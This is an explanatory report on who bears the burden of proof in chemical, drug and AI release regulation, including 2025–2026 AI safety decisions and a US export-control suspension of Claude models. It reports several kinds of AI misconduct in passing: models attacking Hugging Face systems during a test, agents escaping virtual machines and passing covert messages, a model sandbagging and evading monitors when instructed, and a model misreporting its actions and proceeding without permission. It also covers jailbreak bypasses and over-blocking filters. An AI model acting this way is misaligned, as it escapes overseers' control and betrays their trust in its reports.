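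REACH is stricter with certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once such a substance is on a special list, companies need permission to keep using it. They must show either that they adequately control the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. A company whose evidence is insufficient does not get permission.

Registration is weak because a complete file can still contain poor data. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of files in detail, a minimum that the EU later raised to 20%. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they had checked for the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the legal requirements. Companies had kept selling chemicals with inadequate data, contrary to the slogan. The rule can also remove useful chemicals with small sales from the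 market, because the tests may cost more than the company would earn from them.

The table compares the ordinary rule in each system, leaving out accelerated drug approval and the special list of high-concern chemicals.

| System | Who supplies the evidence? | Who loses if it is insufficient? | Standard | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace limits after the benzene case | Mainly OSHA | OSHA, so the old limit stays | Significant risk more likely than not, with cautious assumptions allowed | Workers remain in danger while officials build a case |
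| WTO food rules | The complaining country first, then the government defending its measure | A government without an adequate risk assessment, unless Article 5.7 applies | A risk assessment that reasonably supports the measure | Governments drop useful bans, or keep provisional ones too long |
| US drug approval since 1962 | The company | The company, so the drug stays off the market | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and adequate evidence of safety | Good drugs arrive late or never, and rare harms go unnoticed |
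| EU chemicals registration | The company | The company if data are missing, but usually officials if the data leave the risk unclear | A complete file to register, and an unacceptable risk to restrict | Poor data pass as complete, and testing costs remove useful chemicals |

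## What do AI developers do when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

Under rules they set themselves, some AI developers may release a new model even when they can't rule out that it has a dangerous capability, but only with stronger safeguards. These rules are milder than the one for drug companies, which can't sell a drug in the United States if their evidence is insufficient.

Developers set out rules in their safety frameworks for when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks also contain conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards aren't good enough.

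### Proof of danger or proof of its absence

A developer's framework usually sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the company had to add safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This was stricter than waiting for proof that a model had reached the threshold.

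Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it raises novices' success rate at some task by 5 percentage points. The developer then runs a trial and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the gain. The table shows what the two rules require for three hypothetical results.

| Interval for the gain (percentage points) | Safeguards only after proof of danger | Safeguards unless the trial rules out danger |
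|---|---|---|
| +6 to +14 | Required | Required |
| −3 to +9 | Not required | Required |
| −2 to +3 | Not required | Not required |

The rules lead to different decisions only when the trial is too imprecise to settle the question. Active Site's laboratory trial would be an example, because its interval reached 6 or 7 points. A developer with this threshold and the stricter rule would have added safeguards despite the null result.

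The stricter rule also gives developers a reason to run larger trials. A small trial will rarely show that a model is dangerous, which is convenient for a company under the looser rule but doesn't get it out of adding safeguards under the stricter one. A company could still pass the stricter rule with a large, badly designed trial, for example one with tasks so hard that even a dangerous model wouldn't improve participants' results.

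### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the threshold if it significantly helped people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 requires protection against persistent misuse and against sophisticated criminals who try to steal the model's weights.

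Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing them anyway because it expected that a model would soon need them. It could not determine whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. Its trials with novices had found notable uplift, but they could not show whether anyone would succeed in making a real weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the danger of AI helping individuals make such a weapon is "not yet empirically established" and that nobody can estimate it from solid statistics.

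The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked dangerous ones. Slower classifiers searched conversations afterwards for jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic also offered rewards of up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, copying them at that speed would take a thief a long time.

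Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find. But as Anthropic admits, the released version used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to beat.

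Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make a model less useful to an attacker, since answers from an unprotected model scored "consistently much higher" than those the participants had extracted. But the extracted answers scored slightly higher on one of the eight questions, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic thinks they scored lower on the other seven largely because participants moved on once they had a passing answer. An attacker who kept going might extract better answers.

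Anthropic designed Opus 4's safeguards to stop novices who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that they protected less well against people who need only a little help, as an experienced biologist might. It did not claim that the model was dangerous or that the safeguards would stop every attack. It measured harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023, so later models do not change the baseline.

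Anthropic added that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. This resembles a provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the WTO's food safety agreement, except that a trading partner can bring a WTO case against a government that never reviews its measure.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds: High, for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical, for models that could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

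In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning "as though each new model could reach" High capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can break into well-defended systems through flaws nobody had discovered, or meaningfully help with a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company.

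OpenAI's next rating concerned a more serious threshold, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

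OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Uncertainty about Astra was one reason, and another was that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

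On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the test material in training, so the company built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

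This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability. Whether it meets the definition of Critical is partly a matter of judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and OpenAI's main examples were a browser and an operating system.

The uncertainty about Astra ended quickly because a developer can let a model attack a browser on the developer's own computer and see whether the attack works. No developer can run the equivalent test with a biological weapon. A precautionary rating in biology may therefore last much longer than one in cybersecurity, even if the developer tests just as hard.

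### Does Astra prove the caution right?

OpenAI's finding is some evidence that its warnings deserve attention. Suppose one person thinks that half of all "cannot rule out" announcements will prove correct and a sceptic thinks that one in ten will. One confirmed case is five times as likely on the first view as on the second. Someone who found the two views equally plausible before the finding should now give the first a probability of about 83%. The absence of harm after GPT-2 moved a similar estimate much less, from 50% to 49%.

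The calculation assumes that nobody picked Astra as the example because its warning came true. It also treats OpenAI's finding as reliable, although OpenAI both gave the warning and confirmed it. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent don't count for either side if nobody has settled whether they were above their thresholds.

Whether the precautions of 7 August were reasonable depends on what OpenAI knew then, not on this finding. Even if later tests had placed Astra well below the threshold, the precautions would have been just as sensible, provided that their burden was small compared with the harm they might have prevented.

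Nor does the finding imply that the safeguards worked. OpenAI made a separate judgement that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. On the company's set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten of them would still have a

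1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI has other filters and bans accounts, so the chance of a successful attack would be lower.

OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around the test instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

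### Holding a model back

On 30 September 2026, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. AFP's headline attributed this to "safety concerns", which could mean that Google had found a danger, that it couldn't rule one out, or that its safeguards weren't ready. If Google had found a danger, it would need a better safeguard before lifting the restriction, but if it merely couldn't rule one out, a better test might be enough.

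OpenAI had a clearer reason for holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same month. In an interview reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had observed this misbehaviour in its own tests, so its decision did not depend on how it treated an uncertain result.

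### "The model can't do it"

A developer that wants to release a model can set out its reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls a system "safe enough" if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Other industries whose failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

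Developers have relied mostly on three kinds of argument that a model is safe, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In an inability argument, developers say the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. In a control argument, they say safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability. In an alignment argument, they say the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

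The inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on filters that an attacker might get past. Its first premise is that people could use the model to cause the harm only if it had a certain ability, and its second is that good tests would have revealed this ability. The second premise is a version of R → T (if the release carried the risk, the evidence would meet the test), so its reliability depends on the quality of the tests.

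It becomes harder to defend as models improve. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can score 60 on some test, and outsiders might add up to 15 points to the developer's score with better prompts or tools. The developer can then rule out danger only if its own score is below 45. Four invented models, each 15 points better than the last, would get these verdicts:

| Model | Developer's score | Highest score outsiders might reach | Verdict |
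|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 35 | Danger ruled out |
| Second | 35 | 50 | Danger ruled out |
| Third | 50 | 65 | Cannot rule out danger |
| Fourth | 65 | 80 | Threshold reached |

If capabilities keep rising, a developer should expect to report that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability before it reports that a model has one. This trend also makes such warnings look more accurate than they are. Even if the model that prompted a warning never proves dangerous, the next one soon will, and people may remember the warning as correct. Judging each warning by the model it was about avoids this mistake.

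More capable models may also become harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers told it to. This makes a low score from a model like Astra less reassuring, although it doesn't show that Astra would underperform on its own.

After its Critical finding, OpenAI could no longer use an inability argument for Astra's skill at cyberattacks, so it had to rely on arguments from control and alignment. Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports an alignment argument. But it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. This weakens a control argument that relies on those monitors.

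### Safety cases for training

A model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so developers may need a safety case for training too. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training the model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. For instance, a monitor should be able to alert staff and automatically pause a run before the model does harm.

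OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. Thezvi doubted the plan would be enough but thought fully carrying it out would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now.

OpenAI had a pressing reason to write the guidelines because, earlier in September, it had paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Agents that OpenAI used to attack its own defences still found ways out of the virtual machines isolating them and passed messages to one another through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI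 fixed these flaws, but the tests show why developers also need evidence for the claim that a model can't reach the internet.

OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. On 30 November, OpenAI asked other developers to adopt a similar principle. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants them to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

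### Companies that grade their own work

The most serious weakness of these rules is that the same company usually writes the test, runs it and decides whether it has passed. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, admitted that it had more than one reasonable reading, chose one and concluded that it had met the standard. Its reading may well have been sensible, but a company under commercial pressure could choose a reading because it is easier to meet. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, OpenAI sends its models to its own Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind sends its response plans to its own safety councils.

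Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from older high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. These grades measure what the companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. They still suggest that outsiders can seldom tell from a framework what a company has to do next, because phrases like "may consider" leave the decision open.

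OpenAI's November proposal has the same difficulty. It would set limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

A company can also change its rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Even so, readers could not check Anthropic's announcement that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4, because they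 had no definition of it.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the old pledge was most valuable when competition was close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic delayed its next model later in 2026, so it can still choose to slow down, but other people can't rely on it to do so.

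### The cost to users and the value of a warning

Precautionary safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may do so even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may have to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API will stop.

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will stop 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms will be false. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified if it prevents a catastrophe. It is harder to justify if the model never had the dangerous capability, so a precautionary rating should lead to more testing.

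Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very good. *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a blog post, compares earlier warnings to "flexing muscles at a launch event" but argues that OpenAI's August announcement was different because the company had stopped some of its training. The post is right that such sacrifices make a warning more credible than a press release alone. Help Net Security reports that the new security rules significantly delayed OpenAI's research and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A company that accepts such burdens probably takes the danger seriously, but it could still be mistaken about its size.

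## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems, because Anthropic considered its hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted both versions in a letter that it did not publish.

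### From release to restoration

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models.

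On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in three calls with them, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico report. A person close to the company said the officials first contacted Amodei around noon. The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

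The order was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

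Anthropic's technical staff continued to talk with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

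Lutnick attached terms to lifting the restrictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane therefore calls the outcome a "conditional reprieve" in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

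Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests than before.

### How serious was the weakness?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, presented much of the government's case in public. He wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

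Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor problems. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence and that Amodei's dispute with officials came from a misunderstanding. It later tested several other models, including weaker ones, and reported that many could match what Fable 5 had produced.

If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon demonstrated was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But someone more determined might have got more out of the bypass than Amazon did.

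Anthropic also pointed out that testers, including the US government and the British AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. By Anthropic's own account, the underlying model was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials had some reason to take a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than a similar bypass of a weaker model.

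Nearly all the public technical evidence came from Anthropic, which was losing business while the order stood. The company wrote that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have confirmed this by publishing its results. However, in a letter of 26 June published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Ted Budd cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. CAISI published its tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a month later, so any such instruction did not stop all publication.

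The two accounts of Amodei's "refusal" are easier to reconcile. According to Nolan, the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic announced its new filter 18 days later, so withdrawing the model was probably the only one of the two demands it could have met in time. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model because he thought the officials were mistaken, without refusing to work on a fix.

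The reported weakness also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners.

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says instead that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are understandable because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he named a kind of danger without explaining which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

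Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Lutnick's concern a public factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners worldwide. The restriction was also poorly suited to the weakness Amazon had reported, since an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

### Does missing evidence mean there was no risk?

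More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* put the number at roughly 100. The letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

The signatories were right that the government had not justified the restriction in public. The legal publication Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. But to conclude that there was no real risk, the signatories also had to assume that the government would have published evidence of a real one. This assumption is weak because security agencies often keep good evidence secret. The government's silence is therefore only slight evidence that there was no danger, as is the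 silence of developers who have no duty to report bad results. The signatories also wrote a day before Reuters reported the reason given in Lutnick's letter.

The experts had better reasons than silence to doubt the danger, because they knew from their work how serious such weaknesses usually are and Anthropic had described this one. Their judgement is evidence about the weakness Amazon reported, but it can't rule out a danger known only from secret intelligence.

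They also had the argument that the order could have done more harm than good even if the danger was real, because defenders had lost a useful tool. Lutnick let organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before others, which suggests that officials saw some merit in this argument.

A court ruling against the order might not have settled whether Fable 5 was dangerous either. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the grounds that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Fable 5's users send it questions over the internet and never receive its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it a stretch. If a judge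 had ruled that using Fable 5 was not an export, the order would have been unlawful however dangerous the model was. The department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began.

### Is a government order evidence of danger?

People might instead reason that the government wouldn't have taken such a drastic step without good cause. Officials can see intelligence that outsiders can't, so an order is some evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how readily officials issue orders when there is no serious danger.

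The table compares two invented policies for a government that has received a credible report of a weakness. The last column is for someone who initially gave the weakness a 50% chance of being serious.

| Policy | Chance of an order if the weakness is serious | Chance of an order if it is minor | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is serious, after an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |
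| Act first, then check | 95% | 76% | 1.25 | 56% |

Under the second policy, officials stop more of the dangerous models, but their orders are weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous. It is therefore hard to defend the Fable 5 order both as a quick precaution and as proof of a threat, because the more readily officials act before checking, the less anyone can infer from their decision to act.

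Officials may also have had other motives. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. A US official told The Information, a technology news outlet, that other AI companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. If officials were more willing to act against Anthropic than its rivals, the export control is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous.

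None of this shows that the order was a punishment. Amazon raised the original concern even though it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Amazon's report is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the order is, but it doesn't show how serious the weakness was.

The decision to lift the order is just as ambiguous. Officials might have lifted it because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw, because they had learned that the flaw was minor, or because they had obtained the commitments they wanted. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That statement is compatible with all three explanations.

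### The case for secrecy and speed

A government that explained exactly how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Its evidence might also come from spies or intercepted messages, and it could lose those sources by revealing what it knew. And if it announced a restriction a week ahead, a foreign intelligence service could spend that week using the model.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case that, if officials believed the bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. The Commerce Department could already do this by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had often used such letters to block sales of advanced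 chips to China.

The argument for suspending a model quickly is strongest on the first day. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a weakness is serious, and that a serious one would cause 100 units of harm a day. Suspending the model prevents an expected 10 units of harm a day, so it is worthwhile if the suspension itself causes 4. Now suppose a week of testing lowers the chance to 2%. The suspension then prevents only 2 units of harm a day and still causes 4, so officials should lift it, even though they were right to impose it.

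An urgent order therefore needs an early review, but Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement "until further notice". The need for secrecy also has limits, because a government can keep a weakness from the public while briefing members of Congress in private and giving the details to the company, which has to understand the problem to fix it.

### Criteria, a deadline and a route of appeal

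On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for more explanation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence he had needed before acting, whether other available models had the same abilities, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that officials may have been responding to real concerns, but argued that even a justifiable intervention can do harm if nobody can predict the next one (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability. They also asked what notice companies would get, how long decisions would take, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal.

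The senators warned that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones. This is plausible, but their examples are weak evidence for it. They cite one Chinese laboratory's share price, which roughly doubled after the suspension, but this reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' choices. They also mention a company that used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models. It did so because American models kept refusing its requests, not because the government had suspended one.

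Anthropic and the senators mainly objected to how the government had used its power to stop a release. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too risky, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic asked for a process, set out in law, that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

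Good criteria are hard to write, though. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

It is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about in June than whether the weakness was "minor". But the proposal doesn't say what score would justify suspending a model, and the companies drafting it would themselves be affected by the result. The proposal's first question compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so the same jailbreak would score lower each time a more capable model came out.

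Published criteria could miss a danger nobody had foreseen, so a government might want an emergency power as well. It could be allowed to issue a temporary order on limited evidence but required to meet the published criteria to extend it. The World Trade Organization's rules on provisional food restrictions similarly require governments to seek the missing evidence and review the restrictions.

### The voluntary review

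President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers let the government review their most advanced models before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. If so, the model was suspended three days after its release despite official approval. The suspension may have been reasonable, since Amazon's finding was new, but it limits how much protection a developer can expect from passing the review.

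OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

OpenAI could legally refuse the review, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks. The senators asked whether officials were using the threat of export controls to get models changed, and under what legal authority. If they were, the review was barely voluntary.

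The review reportedly exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, but applies to models that a developer can still withdraw, as Anthropic did within hours.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put forward its own proposal in August and claimed that the government was regularly blocking releases. The congressional letters don't support that claim. They describe one compulsory suspension, which came after the models' release, and one launch that OpenAI limited at the government's request. The government could have pressured other companies privately without it being reported, but a claim that it did so regularly would need separate evidence.

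The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned in July that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice. The senators also wanted a law and asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called on the White House to publish its framework for AI. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually favours regulation, and the R Street Institute, which usually opposes it.

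## Who should bear the burden of proof for AI release measures?

In September 2026, negotiators in the US Senate wanted a law that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Such a law must specify how sure officials need to be that a model is unsafe before they block it, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

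### The costs of the two mistakes

Whoever decides on a release can make two mistakes: releasing a dangerous model, or needlessly withholding an acceptable one. Call the cost of needless withholding 1 unit, and suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L units. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of pL, and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Withholding is therefore warranted when pL is greater than 1 − p, which means when

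p > 1 / (1 + L).

If L is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A government that weighs the mistakes this way should withhold a model even if it is 98% likely to be acceptable. If it withheld fifty such models, about 49 of them would be acceptable, but releasing the other one would have caused a loss of 100 units.

L should include only the harm that withholding would prevent. Suppose attackers could do 90% of the damage with models already public. Withholding the new model would then prevent only 10 of the 100 units, so L is 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%.

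Every standard of proof implies a value of L. "More likely than not" puts the threshold at 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. A government that believes L is 100 but has to meet this standard must allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from releasing the model is 40 units, compared with 0.6 from withholding it. The main opinion in the benzene case set this standard but softened it by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions.

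### How strong does a null result have to be?

A developer can run tests to show that p is below the threshold. Kaur uses the costs of the two mistakes to work out how strong a clean result must be. Release is warranted when the odds that the model is dangerous are no higher than 1/L. A clean result multiplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test, by its likelihood ratio Λ. It is therefore strong enough if

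Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

The table applies this formula with L = 100. The last two columns assume that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one.

| Probability of danger before the test | Highest Λ that permits release | Clean prompts needed if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1% | Clean prompts needed if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 92,097 |
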